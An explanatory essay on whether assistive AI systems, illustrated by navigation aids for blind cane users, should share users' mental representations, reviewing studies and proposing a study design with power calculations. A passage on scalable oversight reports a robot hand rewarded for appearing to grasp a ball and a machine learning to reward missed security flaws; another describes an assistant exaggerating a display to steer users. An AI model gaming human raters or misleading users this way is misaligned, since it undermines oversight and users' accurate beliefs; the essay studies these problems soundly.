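Translation errors led to a wrong answer for 11 of the 16 passages. Accepting every translation would have earned 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6 points, and replacing every sentence would have earned 0. Participants averaged 45 points, so they had some idea of which sentences to replace. They were still far from the maximum, which would be 159 if every passage had four sentences and each of those 11 passages needed only one sentence replaced.

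People with intermediate or fluent French improved with practice, but those with basic French tended to replace more sentences than necessary. Participants readily learned that incomplete or unnatural English was a warning sign. They found it much harder to use the topic to predict errors, although the translator did worse on sport than on science. Practice seems to help most when users can notice the features that go with errors. But someone who knows French can also tell that a particular translation is wrong without having a mental model of the translator.

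The researchers also compared two kinds of help, with 15 people in each group:

| Help | Questions answered correctly | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted translation errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlighting errors led to the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people often replaced whatever the program highlighted. They got better results without learning much about when the translator fails. Transcripts seemed more useful, but the evidence is weak. With transcripts, people with intermediate French scored higher (56.7 against 30.0) and fluent speakers scored lower (54.2 against 71.0), but each average comes from only five or six people.

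Good explanations can make a system predictable even if it represents the task very differently from how its users do. In another experiment, Druce and colleagues paired people with an AI in the strategy game StarCraft II. Players could choose when to let the AI control some of their soldiers. The researchers planted failures that affected about a third of the enemy waves. For example, if there was an enemy in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, the AI stopped attacking and just moved towards the enemies.

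After studying explanations of the AI's actions, players were better at deciding when to use it. They often lured enemies out of the bottom-left quarter to prevent the failure. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the result. Experienced players have no obvious reason to distinguish odd from even numbers of marines, but once they knew that the AI did, they could predict its behavior and work around it.

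Some players kept their wrong mental models. They described the AI as "scared of the big enemies", or rejected a correct explanation because a human would never fail that way. The researchers had to show them contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour and have them read explanations aloud and reflect on them.

Understanding a system better doesn't always lead to better decisions, either. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Some watched a video about how to use the assistant, while others watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better but produced letters with more grammatical errors, perhaps because they trusted it too much. In a pilot with eight people, the group that knew how the assistant worked had accepted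 a smaller share of flawed suggestions, which shows the risk of relying on very small studies.

### From a shared representation to better prediction

If an aid makes the same distinctions as the traveller and uses them in the same way, she can predict its next instruction by asking herself what she would do. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* reports a link between shared mental models and better performance in human teams, which gives this some support. But to predict the aid, she also has to realise that it plans as she does, and its failures have to depend on things she can perceive.

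None of the experiments above compared a system that matched its users' representation of the task with one that didn't. Suppose travellers correctly forecast 90% of Machine B's instructions and 70% of Machine A's. The difference could arise because Machine B represents the lobby as walls and landmarks, as travellers do, but there are at least four other possible explanations. Only an experiment that varies the representation separately could rule them out.

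The travellers may have had more practice with Machine B, or tried it second, when they already knew the lobby. Even a few rounds of feedback made a large difference in the trivia study.

Machine B may also be easier to predict only because its behavior is simpler. It has three points and two links in the lobby, so it can give only a few instructions, while Machine A can send someone at any angle. A machine that always gave the instruction "follow the wall on your right" would be perfectly predictable but often useless. To rule out this explanation, the designer would have to compare Machine B with an equally simple machine that divides the lobby differently.

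Better explanations are another possibility. Machine B names the wall the traveller should follow, so she learns something about how it plans. A designer could also explain Machine A, for example by telling users that it takes the shortest clear path. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how well a system performs on particular groups of cases. A warning such as "this aid often misses glass doors" could help a traveller whether the aid stores a grid or a graph.

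Finally, if travellers have to predict whether a machine will be right, Machine B may score better because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose 95% of its instructions are right, compared with 80% of Machine A's. Travellers who always expect success will forecast Machine B correctly 95% of the time and Machine A 80% of the time. They have learned nothing about when either machine fails, so their corrected score is 0 for both.

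A match could even make some of users' predictions worse. When Machine B tells the traveller to follow the wall to the desk, it describes the route as she would. She may then expect it to detect whatever she would notice, including a suitcase against the wall. If its map contains only walls and landmarks, it will direct her into the suitcase.

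## When does a shared representation make a system easier to correct, and when is it not needed?

If Machine B directs a traveller into a suitcase and she only wants to correct the current walk, she and the machine need very little shared representation. She steps around the suitcase, and the machine updates her position and continues from there. Changing what the machine does next time is harder, because it has to infer what she meant, and it can only interpret her correction using features it already represents.

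### Learning the wrong lesson

Suppose a version of Machine A learns its user's preferences from her corrections. It gives each route a reward R that depends on two features. L is the length of the route in metres, and C is the clearance, meaning her average distance in metres from the nearest wall or object:

R = −L + wC

The weight w starts at 1, so the machine gives priority to short routes with plenty of room. In the hotel lobby, it sends the woman with the long cane straight across the floor to the lifts. She says, "Keep me by the wall" and follows the two walls instead.

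The machine takes this as evidence that the route along the walls has the higher reward, which is true only if w is below about −3.1. Suppose the machine estimates that w is −4.

| Route to the lifts | L | C | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the floor | 25 | 3.75 | −21.25 | −40 |
| Along the walls | 35 | 0.5 | −34.5 | −37 |

The machine now chooses the walls, so the correction seems to have worked, but it has learned that she likes to be close to things.

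The next morning she goes to the breakfast room, where two 20-metre routes lead to the buffet. One follows a wall and has a clearance of 0.5 metres. The other winds between tables and chairs and has a clearance of 0.4 metres. Before her correction, the machine would have chosen the wall route, which scored −19.5 against −19.6 for the table route. Now it chooses the table route, which scores −21.6 against −22 for the wall route, so her correction has made the machine worse at what she asked for.

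The missing feature is U, the number of metres she walks without an edge within reach of her cane. If the reward were −L + C − vU, any v above 0.53 would explain her correction, and with a v of 1 the machine would choose the wall in both rooms. Adding U makes it possible for the machine to learn the right reward, but one correction may not be enough. If the machine could adjust both w and v, it might still learn the wrong weights, because a w of −4 and a v of 0 also fit her correction.

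A machine can sometimes detect that a feature is missing. If she corrects it again in the breakfast room, w has to be above 0 to explain why she prefers the wall to the tables, but below −3.1 to explain what she did in the lobby. No value satisfies both, so the machine could ask her what it has overlooked. This only works if the machine has no other way to account for both corrections. If it could also change the weight on length, it could conclude that she prefers longer walks, which would explain both.

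### The argument for aligning representations explicitly

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that many failures in robot learning occur because the person and the robot represent the task differently. When a person demonstrates a task, corrects a robot or compares two of its attempts, her input depends on how she represents the task. The robot interprets that input as if she represented the task the same way it does. If the representations differ, the robot may learn and pursue the wrong reward. After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu, Peng and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to expect the representations to match on their own.

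Designers can write a list of features, but they can't foresee everything that every user will care about. A neural network that learns directly from camera images has plenty of information, but it needs widely varied examples to learn what matters, and may otherwise rely on coincidences. Bobu and colleagues therefore want robots to explicitly learn people's representations as well as the task. Because one representation can serve many tasks, they expect this to take less human effort overall.

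They score alignment as

alignment = −min_F Σₛ ‖Fᵀφ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λd

φ_R(s) lists the robot's feature values in situation s, and φ_H(s) lists the person's. The translation F estimates each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's. The first term penalises the error that remains with the best translation. The second adds a penalty of λ for each of the robot's d features.

No weighted sum of length and clearance gives the number of metres without an edge, so the two-feature machine would score badly. But under the formula, the robot's features can differ from the person's as long as a simple calculation can recover hers from the robot's. This is a much weaker condition than the word "alignment" suggests.

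### Learning features from people

People can teach a system a feature it is missing. Bobu and colleagues mention feature traces, in which a person leads the robot from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. The cane user could walk from the south wall to the middle of the lobby. Each point on her path is worse for following the wall than every earlier point, so ten points give the machine 45 comparisons.

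In one experiment, a robot first learned features one at a time from human input, then used them to learn rewards. These rewards had a third of the error of rewards learned from raw input. The advantage disappeared when the features were noisy, so badly taught features may not help.

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, tested a method for robots that learn from video. The user watches three videos of robot behaviour at a time and ranks them by preference. The method then adjusts the last layer of an image-recognition network so that videos she values similarly are close together in its representation. The robot then earns a reward when its behaviour resembles a preferred video in this representation. All of the user's feedback therefore goes into training the representation rather than learning the reward directly.

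In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to learn that the user wanted two objects pushed to a goal together instead of one at a time. With the new method, the arm succeeded about 70% of the time after 150 rankings, roughly as often as when it trained on the user's true reward, and about 45% of the time after only 25 rankings. When it learned the reward directly from the same 150 rankings, or used ready-made image representations, it succeeded about 10% of the time or less.

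The researchers also mapped which parts of the image affected each representation most. With the new method, these were mainly the objects and the goal. When the arm learned the reward directly, they included irrelevant areas such as the background, an error similar to confusing "by the wall" with "close to things".

After training on videos of one make of robot arm, the representation also guided another make about as well as the true reward did. In a simpler simulation, a representation learned from videos of a short stick pushing objects succeeded about 80% of the time with a longer stick, compared with 60% with the short one, because the longer stick suited the task better. These results are good signs that the representations captured something about the task and not only about the robot in the videos.

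None of these tests involved a real user. A program ranked the videos with a formula, which for the pushing task combined the objects' distance from the goal with their distance from each other. The experiments show that a robot can recover the features in a researcher's formula, which is easier than recovering the features a person uses. The comparison with learning the reward directly was slightly uneven, because the new method used ten expert demonstrations as well as the rankings. In the simpler simulation, learning the reward directly worked nearly as well on one of the two tasks.

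Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, then tried the method on a real robot arm with real preferences. For each of three tasks, they collected 20 rankings and used the reward learned from them to generate 200 artificial rankings for training. The user then judged the robot's behaviour in 15 arrangements of the objects. The table gives the share the user judged good.

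| Preference | Before training | 20 rankings, used for the representation | 20 rankings, used for the reward | 60 rankings, used for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hold a fork by its handle and place it gently | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hold a bag of crisps by its edges | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts out of 15, but the gains over using the same 20 rankings for the reward are much larger. Saving this many rankings matters because collecting 200 for one task took about a day. A blind traveller would have to walk a route to judge it, so she could give even less feedback.

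Neither paper measured how a person represents the task. The method finds features that predict what someone prefers, but two people could prefer the same grip for different reasons. If one user dislikes touching the inside of a cup and another likes handles, 20 rankings of cups with handles may not distinguish them, but a cup without a handle would.

### Alignment between teacher and student

When users correct a system, they are teaching it. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, studied the reverse, with machines teaching 480 people. Teacher and student each had the same items arranged on a grid. The teacher knew every item's category and revealed one example from each, and the student then had to label the rest. In some versions the items were plain grid positions, and in others they were stick-figure dinosaurs whose features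 varied with their position.

The researchers reduced alignment by swapping items, so that neighbours on the teacher's grid could be far apart on the student's. An example typical of its category for the teacher could then mislead the student, who would naturally give nearby items the same label.

In general, students did better when their grid was more like the teacher's, and the effect was large enough to make up for many teacher errors. A teacher who made no errors but had an alignment of 0.3 got about the same results as one who mislabelled 40% of the items but had an alignment of 0.8. The researchers varied the error rate afterwards, in the analysis, which is weaker evidence than an experiment in which people learn from teachers with different error rates.

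When each category filled a column of the grid, higher alignment didn't reliably mean better results. Many participants apparently didn't expect columns, and some labelled the grid in tile-like patterns instead of extending each label to its neighbours. Sharing a layout with the teacher helped less when students had their own ideas about how categories should look. A learning machine also has built-in biases, and the clearance example shows how they can make teaching fail even when the teacher makes no errors.

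The simulations also included a teacher that chose examples to suit its students. With one student, this worked as well as full alignment, but as the class grew, average performance fell quickly and then levelled off. One set of examples can't suit many different students, just as one representation can't match a divided group of travellers.

These lessons lasted one round, and students had no indication of how reliable their teacher was. A traveller can see how her aid responds to a correction and correct it again, so a poor match may slow her down without making correction impossible. The study also didn't test people teaching machines, but it suggests that designers should check how a machine interprets corrections before blaming users for bad ones.

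### Correcting the machine's state

A user may also want to correct what the machine has recorded about the situation. If her aid announces a wall on her right and she feels nothing there with her cane, she could correct it. Raman and colleagues studied machines that allow this. One part of the machine turns an image into yes-or-no concepts, such as "Is the paddle above the centre?", and another part chooses an action from those concepts alone. If someone corrects a concept, the action can change immediately.

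Their algorithm selects a limited number of concepts from a longer list. It tries to ensure that situations with the same concepts also have similar values for each action, which keeps the ε in the abstraction bound small. To test corrections, they deliberately undertrained the machines in four games so that there would be errors to fix. They then set a random half of the selected concepts to their true values. After these corrections, machines with concepts from the algorithm earned more reward than the best alternative:

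| Game | Advantage after correction |
|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 40% |
| MiniGrid (finding a key and opening a door) | 87% |
| Pong | 4% |
| Boxing | 0.5% |

These percentages don't measure how much the corrections helped, because the same machines were already ahead before anyone corrected them. The gains in Pong and Boxing are also small. Still, the results support the idea that correcting a concept is only useful if the machine's choice of action depends on that concept.

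A second version of the algorithm accounted for how accurately the machine could detect each concept. It sometimes did worse after corrections, because it had chosen concepts to suit the machine's original errors. Suppose an aid's camera is bad at detecting whether a wall is within reach. A designer might replace that concept with one the camera detects well, such as the floor's brightness. But a cane user can check the wall herself and can't check the brightness, so the designer would have removed the concept she was best able to correct.

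This test also had no human participants. The corrections came from a program that always knew the right answer. The concepts were understandable, but nobody checked whether players think in terms of them. On a dataset of bird photographs, the algorithm selected the same 112 of 312 concepts that researchers had previously chosen by hand, but so did a much simpler rule that picks the concepts that vary most. The match is therefore not strong evidence that selecting concepts by their relevance to decisions produces the ones people would choose.

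### What an exact match would leave out

A machine that assists a long cane user is most useful near a sign that hangs at head height because its representation differs from hers. Her cane sweeps the ground and can pass under the sign. If the machine distinguished only what she can feel with the cane, it would treat "sign ahead" and "clear path" as the same state, even though she needs to stop for the sign.

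Bobu and colleagues' formula would penalize the machine for this difference. A feature for head-height hazards doesn't help recover any feature the user has, so it only adds λ to the penalty. The penalty has a purpose, since irrelevant features give the machine more ways to misread a correction. But a feature missing from the user's representation can still matter to her safety, so a designer who used this score to choose between two aids might reject the safer one.

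A more sensible requirement is that the machine can express the user's distinctions, even if it also makes others. Machine A, for example, could calculate U for any route from its grid. If its reward includes U, the machine can learn the right lesson from "keep me by the wall" while still planning in squares.

However, translation can't supply information the machine never recorded. If the grid marks a wall and a tight row of chairs the same way, no program can tell from the grid which is safe to follow. The designer then needs another sensor or a better map.

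### Choosing what to tell the user

The machine also has to turn its information into something the user can act on. The assistant in *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) does this with a model of the user's beliefs. It estimates the true situation, predicts what the user would believe after each possible output, and picks the output that would bring the user's beliefs closest to its own estimate.

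The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures closeness. If the assistant is certain where the user is, the divergence reduces to −ln p, where p is the probability the user gives to her true position. Suppose a traveller thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four places in the lobby. "There is a wall beside you" is true in all four, so p stays at 0.25 and the divergence is 1.39. The assistant should instead say "The reception desk is in front of you", which is true in only one of them, so p becomes 1 and the divergence falls to 0.

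Reddy and colleagues tested this with a simulated blind user in a 3D model of a house. The user knew where every object was but could take in only one at a time.

| | Random visible object | Object chosen by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 73% | 100% |
| Average number of steps | 70.9 | 38.6 |
| Typical probability given to the true position | 0.18 | 0.49 |

The assistant tended to name distinctive things, such as gym equipment, paintings and showers, while the random choices were often walls, floors and ceilings, which are everywhere. So an accurate list of visible objects is a poor guide to which ones someone needs to hear about.

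The simulated user had the same map as the assistant, and the assistant knew exactly how she updated her beliefs. The simulation therefore shows the value of tracking what a user knows, but it doesn't test translation between two ways of organising a house.

A study with 12 people is closer to such a test. Participants moved around a small on-screen grid, guided by text about one object at a time. Their map left out some of the objects. An assistant that assumed they had the full map kept mentioning objects they couldn't place. Another version learned from participants' movements that they ignored these objects, and mentioned only distinctive ones that were on their map. With this version, participants approached their goals faster than without assistance. The assistant kept its fuller map and used the part that participants shared.

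The evidence has some gaps. One person's movements were too noisy to learn from, so the researchers pooled data from several people who all had the same map, whereas real travellers differ more. People always used the learning assistant last, so practice may have helped them, although practice alone would not easily explain why their performance improved sharply when the assistant was introduced. The researchers also couldn't measure what these people believed, so they don't know whether better beliefs caused the improvement.

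In another task, the same 12 people landed a spacecraft in a video game. They seemed to underestimate its tilt, so the assistant exaggerated the tilt indicator, and they kept the craft more level. Similarly, if a traveller always turns too little, a navigation aid could tell her to turn 45 degrees when she needs to turn 37. That might get her to the lifts, but it would give her a wrong idea of where they are, and the same instruction will send her off course if she learns to turn accurately. It is much safer for an assistant to select which true information to give.

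### Feedback that depends on a mistaken belief

Users' feedback depends on what they believe happened, which may differ from what actually happened. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) cite a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it. Lang and Forré propose that a machine should treat such feedback as a response to what the person believed happened, which makes the reward good evidence that people value grasping.

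In their theory, a person's rating is

rating = e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ + … + eₙrₙ

where eₖ is how strongly she believes feature k to be present and rₖ is how much she values it. If the machine knows her beliefs, it can use enough ratings to work out her values.

Suppose a traveller rates three otherwise identical walks. She gives 5 to a walk without a hanging sign and 5 to a walk that takes her dangerously close to a sign she doesn't notice. On the third walk she brushes against a sign and gives it 1. A machine that uses only what happened averages the two walks with signs to 3 and estimates that a sign lowers her rating by 2 points. A machine that also takes into account that she didn't notice the first sign estimates a drop of 4 points.

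If the rater never notices a sign, her ratings contain no information about signs. They are consistent with any value the machine might assign to signs, including a positive one. In Lang and Forré's example, a reviewer misses a security flaw in a piece of code. A machine could learn from the reviewer's ratings to reward security flaws. If the reviewer notices the flaw in one other piece of code, the machine can recover the right value, even though the earlier mistake remains.

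Nobody can list all of a person's features and beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can stand in for the true one. The broader model is sufficient if a linear translation converts its features into the person's and also reproduces her beliefs about what she observed. This is a mathematical argument that a machine can learn someone's values without matching her representation. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but this is still untested.

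The broader model can need more feedback, while a closer match lets a machine learn from fewer corrections. In one example, four ratings of children's stories reveal how a child values four features. A model with 40 features could need 40 ratings that each add something new, unless its designers already know something about the values. With too few ratings, several sets of values will remain possible, and some may lead to bad routes.

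### Changing the user's model

Sometimes the user's mental model is what should change. A traveller who is mistaken about which side of the building the lifts are on may reject a correct instruction. If the machine treats her objection as a correction and copies her belief, it will lead her the wrong way. She will find the machine easy to predict, and she will have no reason to correct it until she fails to find the lifts.

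*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a robot and its user should update each other. The robot stores its knowledge of the task as a list of facts. When the user interrupts, or does something the robot didn't predict, the two discuss it, and a language model decides which of them lacks a fact. The robot then either updates its own list and explains the change, or tells the user the missing fact and asks her to repeat it. The paper describes a planned study in which people and a robot prepare a dinner party, but has no results yet.

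In the planned study, both sides start with facts that are correct but incomplete, so they only need to exchange the missing facts. A false belief is harder to correct because somebody has to decide which side is wrong. The proposal also treats the process as finished when each side can predict the other's actions well enough, which a traveller and an aid would achieve even if both had the same wrong location for the lifts.

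An aid can use the same distinctions as the user without sharing her beliefs. For example, it can represent the lobby as walls and landmarks, as she does, but disagree with her about where the lifts are. Either of them can check where the lifts are, so the aid should look for evidence and tell her what it finds. The choice between walking 35 metres beside a wall and 25 across open floor is hers, so the aid should defer to her.

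### When to match and when to translate

None of these experiments compared a machine that shares its users' representation with one that translates its own into theirs, so the conditions for preferring either one are based partly on argument.

A match matters most when users can give only a few corrections and expect each one to hold in new places. A traveller who corrects her aid twice a week can't supply dozens of ratings, so the features she has in mind should be among the few that its reward depends on. A match also matters when she has to correct the aid's state as she walks. Saying "there's no wall here" helps only if the aid acts on whether there is a wall and she can tell for herself.

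Translation is enough when the machine records the information needed to make the user's distinctions, and when the translated features affect how it plans and learns as well as what it says. The translation also has to work in places other than those the designer used to build it. For example, "close to things" worked as a translation of "by the wall" at first, but it failed when the traveller went to breakfast.

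For some purposes, the user and the machine need to share even less. To stop the aid or override a single turn, she only needs a command that always works. A warning she understands in time is enough for her to avoid a sign at head height, however the machine represents the sign.

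## What study would test a claimed match?

One study could test both whether Machine B represents space as experienced cane users do and whether such a match helps anyone. "Experienced cane users" could mean people who have travelled alone with a long cane every week for at least five years. First, researchers would separately measure how the cane users and the machine represent space. Then they would swap Machine B's representation for a different one and see whether people found the machine harder to predict and correct.

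### Results that would count against the claim

Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish the results that would make them give up the claim. Otherwise they could rescue it afterwards, for example by picking the Pathfinder setting that makes two networks look most alike. Any of these results should count against it:

- Cane users agree so little with one another that they have no common model for a machine to match.
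- Machine B's answers agree with cane users' answers clearly less well than cane users agree among themselves, or no better than with the answers of sighted people or guide-dog users.
- Machine B matches cane users on one kind of test but not on another.
- When someone changes Machine B's record of which edges a traveller can follow, its directions stay the same.

Poor results in the second stage would instead count against the belief that a match makes a machine easier to use.

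### Stage one: measuring people and machine separately

The hotel lobby has too few places for a good test, so researchers could use six public buildings with large halls and list at least eight features in each. Participants would explore each hall with their canes for 15 minutes. They would have no navigation aid, because Machine B's directions might teach them to think in walls and landmarks, and a match would then show only that they had learned this from the directions.

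In most buildings, the edges a cane user can follow join things that are close together. Someone who thinks in distances would then give much the same answers as someone who thinks in edges. To separate the two, the researchers should choose halls that contain all four kinds of pair in this table:

| Pair | Edge to follow? | Distance | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information desk and café | Yes | 5 m | Close | Close |
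| Information desk and stairs | Yes | 12 m | Far | Close |
| Information desk and bench | No | 5 m | Close | Far |
| Information desk and cloakroom | No | 12 m | Far | Far |

Only the stairs and the bench distinguish the machines. If a cane user groups the desk with the stairs and not the bench, her answer favours Machine B. Other pairs can separate edges from size, as the skylight and the guide strip did.

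The researchers first interview each participant. In a study of how blind people understand websites, Kanchi and colleagues asked people how they explore an unfamiliar site before introducing the term "mental model", to avoid influencing their answers. Similarly, the researchers should ask "How did you find the stairs?" and not mention walls until the participant does. The participant then answers odd-one-out questions about the hall.

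In the other test, a researcher blocks one connection with a luggage trolley and asks the participant to walk to the stairs. Her detour shows which other connections she relies on, without her having to judge or explain anything. She might choose the detour out of caution, but caution wouldn't affect her odd-one-out answers. Since tests of spatial knowledge often disagree, a match on both tests would be much better evidence than a match on one.

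A program works out Machine B's answers to the same questions. It finds the odd one out by counting the links between features, and reads the detours from the machine's planned routes. Whoever writes the program shouldn't have seen the participants' answers, because there is more than one reasonable way to count links. The researchers also remove edges from Machine B's record to check that its directions change. For comparison, they give both tests to sighted people and guide-dog users.

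### Stage two: swapping the representation

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) made a similar swap with images in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*. One neural network learned only to classify chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not. Another also learned to reproduce people's judgements of which images look alike. For each new X-ray, people without medical training saw the most similar example from each class, chosen by one of the networks, and made their own diagnosis. Their accuracy was 79.1% with the second network's examples, 15.3% higher than with the first network's.

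In a simulation with pictures of invented insects, both networks classified perfectly, but the second still chose more helpful examples in most conditions. The advantage almost disappeared (75.9% against 75.3%) when the simulated person judged similarity only by features irrelevant to the task. A shared representation may therefore help only if the features people attend to matter for the task. Liu, Tian and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict what a network would do, so the study of Machine B has to add a prediction task.

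Machine A is too complex for a fair comparison, so the researchers should build a "crossing version" of Machine B instead. This version has the same landmarks and number of links as Machine B, but its links are short, clear paths across the floor instead of edges. Both versions run on the same phone and give directions in the same short sentences, such as "Left, to the café." Neither mentions walls, because mentioning them could reveal how the machine plans.

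A study of the navigation app *NavGraph* shows that such a comparison is feasible. Ten fully blind cane users tried two apps that differed almost only in how they chose the next target and when they corrected the user. The researchers built the comparison app themselves because a commercial one would have differed in other ways too.

Each participant uses one version per visit and does four things:

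1. She practises on ten short routes in a hall she explored in stage one.
2. She stops at 20 points and says what the aid will tell her to do next, then hears its instruction.
3. She hears instructions based on planted errors and tells the aid in her own words what is wrong.
4. She travels in a hall she has never visited and forecasts the aid's instructions there too.

In the familiar hall, she could forecast well by remembering what the aid said during practice. Using the new hall tests whether she can predict how the aid handles a place unfamiliar to both of them. It also tests whether her corrections last. For example, if she has corrected the aid for treating a row of loose chairs as an edge, it shouldn't do so in the new hall.

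Half of the planted errors should concern edges and half open floor. If they all concerned edges, Machine B would be bound to win, because only it can store those corrections. The same program should interpret participants' words for both versions.

Half of the participants should start with each version, and each version should be used equally often in each hall. Otherwise, a difference between the versions could come from practice or from the halls. *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses* (Gogate, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that blind students averaged 2.0 collisions on an indoor course with a cane and smart glasses, and 4.3 with the cane alone. But the students seem to have walked with the cane alone first, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing the course.

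Participants should hear the same number of instructions during practice with each version. At the forecasting stops, "left", "right" and "forward" should each be correct equally often for both versions, so guessing earns the same score with either. The researcher who walks with the participant shouldn't know which version is running, or her tone of voice might give away the answer.

Participants should make a few forecasts before hearing either version, and the researchers can score these against both. If the forecasts fit Machine B better, participants already expected a machine to plan as Machine B does.

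Results from the two stages can also support each other. If a match is what helps, people whose stage-one answers are closest to Machine B's should gain the most from using it. With 24 people, however, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting this relationship only if the correlation were about 0.54 or higher.

### Checking that the versions are equally competent

If Machine B gets people to their destinations more often, they may predict it better simply because they expect good directions. The researchers can check much of this without participants. They run both versions on a thousand journeys through each hall's map and keep only journeys where the two routes differ in length by less than 5%.

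Routes of equal length can differ in difficulty, because cane users can veer on open floor. *NavGraph* kept its routes away from walls so that people would rely on the instructions alone, but a test of Machine B needs walls. It could limit crossings to six metres, so that a 10-degree error would put someone about a metre off course, probably close enough to find the target with a cane. Cane users who aren't in the main study should try the routes first, so that the researchers can drop any pair where one route is clearly harder.

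During the main study, they compare arrivals, walking times, wrong turns and collisions. The definition of a collision strongly affects this comparison. Zheng and colleagues counted only contacts with the body, while Gogate and colleagues also counted contacts with the cane. Counting cane contacts would make Machine B look dangerous because it sends people along walls.

Finding no significant difference between the versions doesn't show that they are equally good, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

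An equivalence test requires positive evidence that any difference is small. The researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, such as 10% of walking time. They test two hypotheses, that Machine B is at least 10% slower and that it is at least 10% faster. If they can reject both at the 5% level, the versions count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10% and +10%.

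In *NavGraph*'s published results, people walked for an average of 368 seconds with one app and 364 with the other, which wasn't a significant difference. The reported spreads imply that the differences between each person's two times had a standard deviation of about 51 seconds. With ten people, the 90% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about −26 to +34 seconds. The apps therefore pass an equivalence test with limits of 10% (37 seconds) but fail one with limits of 5% (18 seconds).

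The researchers can use the same method to check that the halls are equally difficult. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* used equivalence tests to show that response times on four versions of a test differed by less than 0.6 standard deviations.

### How many people does the study need?

Suppose the smallest gain worth having is 15 percentage points in forecast accuracy, and the differences between each person's two scores have a standard deviation of 25. The effect size is 15/25 = 0.6. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people is roughly

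n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.6)² = 21.8

This approximation gives 22 people, and an exact calculation gives 24. Smaller gains need many more:

| Gain in accuracy | People needed to detect it | People needed to rule out a difference this large |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 24 | 25 |
| 10 points | 52 | 54 |
| 5 points | 199 | 215 |

The last column comes from Lakens's figures for equivalence tests and assumes the true difference is zero. The 10-point row is consistent with *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, where Brysbaert (2019) recommends more than 50 people for an effect of 0.4 in a simple comparison of this kind.

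With eight people, the rough formula gives a detectable effect of one standard deviation, or 25 points, and an exact calculation gives 29. *NavGraph* needed only ten people because its main effect was large, a drop in the average number of instructions from 77 to 54, or about 1.3 standard deviations of the differences. *NavGraph* chose its number of participants after analysing the first eight, which is risky because an effect estimated from eight people can be far too high.

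Suppose people forecast Machine B's instructions 2 points better than the crossing version's. That difference wouldn't be significant with either 24 people or eight. With 24, the 90% confidence interval would run from about −7 to +11 points, so the researchers could rule out a 15-point difference and conclude that the swap had little effect. With eight, it would run from about −15 to +19, so they couldn't rule out a worthwhile gain.

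The same applies to stage one. If Machine B agrees with cane users slightly less than they agree with one another, the researchers can't claim a match just because the gap isn't statistically significant. They need to show that the gap is smaller than a limit they set in advance.

### Working with a small population

Recruiting 24 experienced cane users is hard but realistic. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021) found a median of 18 participants in 477 papers with user studies. Eighteen people would be enough to detect a gain of about 18 points.

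*Toward Inclusion and Accessibility in Visualization Research* (2022) warns against using non-disabled participants to fill out a sample, and recommends recruiting through local disability services. In *Multimodal Navigation and Virtual Companion System*, sighted testers finished a route in about seven minutes without a cane and eight with one, so someone relying on those results might conclude that the cane was optional.

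Asking each person for more forecasts reduces the luck in her score, but this helps only up to a point. If accuracy is around 70% and each person makes 20 forecasts per version, luck accounts for about a third of the variance in the differences. With 80 forecasts per version, the study would need 19 people instead of 24. Even with unlimited forecasts, it would need 17, because people would still differ in how much they gain.

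For this reason, *Power Contours* recommends planning the number of people and the number of trials together. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend studies that test a few people many times and treat each person as a separate replication. Many of their examples come from vision research, where measurements are precise and people differ little. Blind travellers differ a lot, so *How Many Participants?* may be a better guide. For 14 of the 19 reaction-time effects it examined, adding people strongly increased the chance of detecting the effect.

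The analysis also has to account for forecasts by the same person being related. Eight people who make 60 forecasts each provide less evidence than 480 people who make one each. A multilevel model accounts for this by estimating both the average gain and how much it varies between people and between halls. Large variation between halls would suggest that Machine B's advantage depends on the building.

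If only a handful of people can take part, a single-case design can at least show whether the swap matters for each of them. One participant might use each version on five visits, in random order and in a different hall each time. There are 252 possible orders, so if the version made no difference, all five of her scores with Machine B would be higher than all five with the crossing version only once in 252 times. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* cites professional guidelines that call for demonstrating an effect on at least three occasions.

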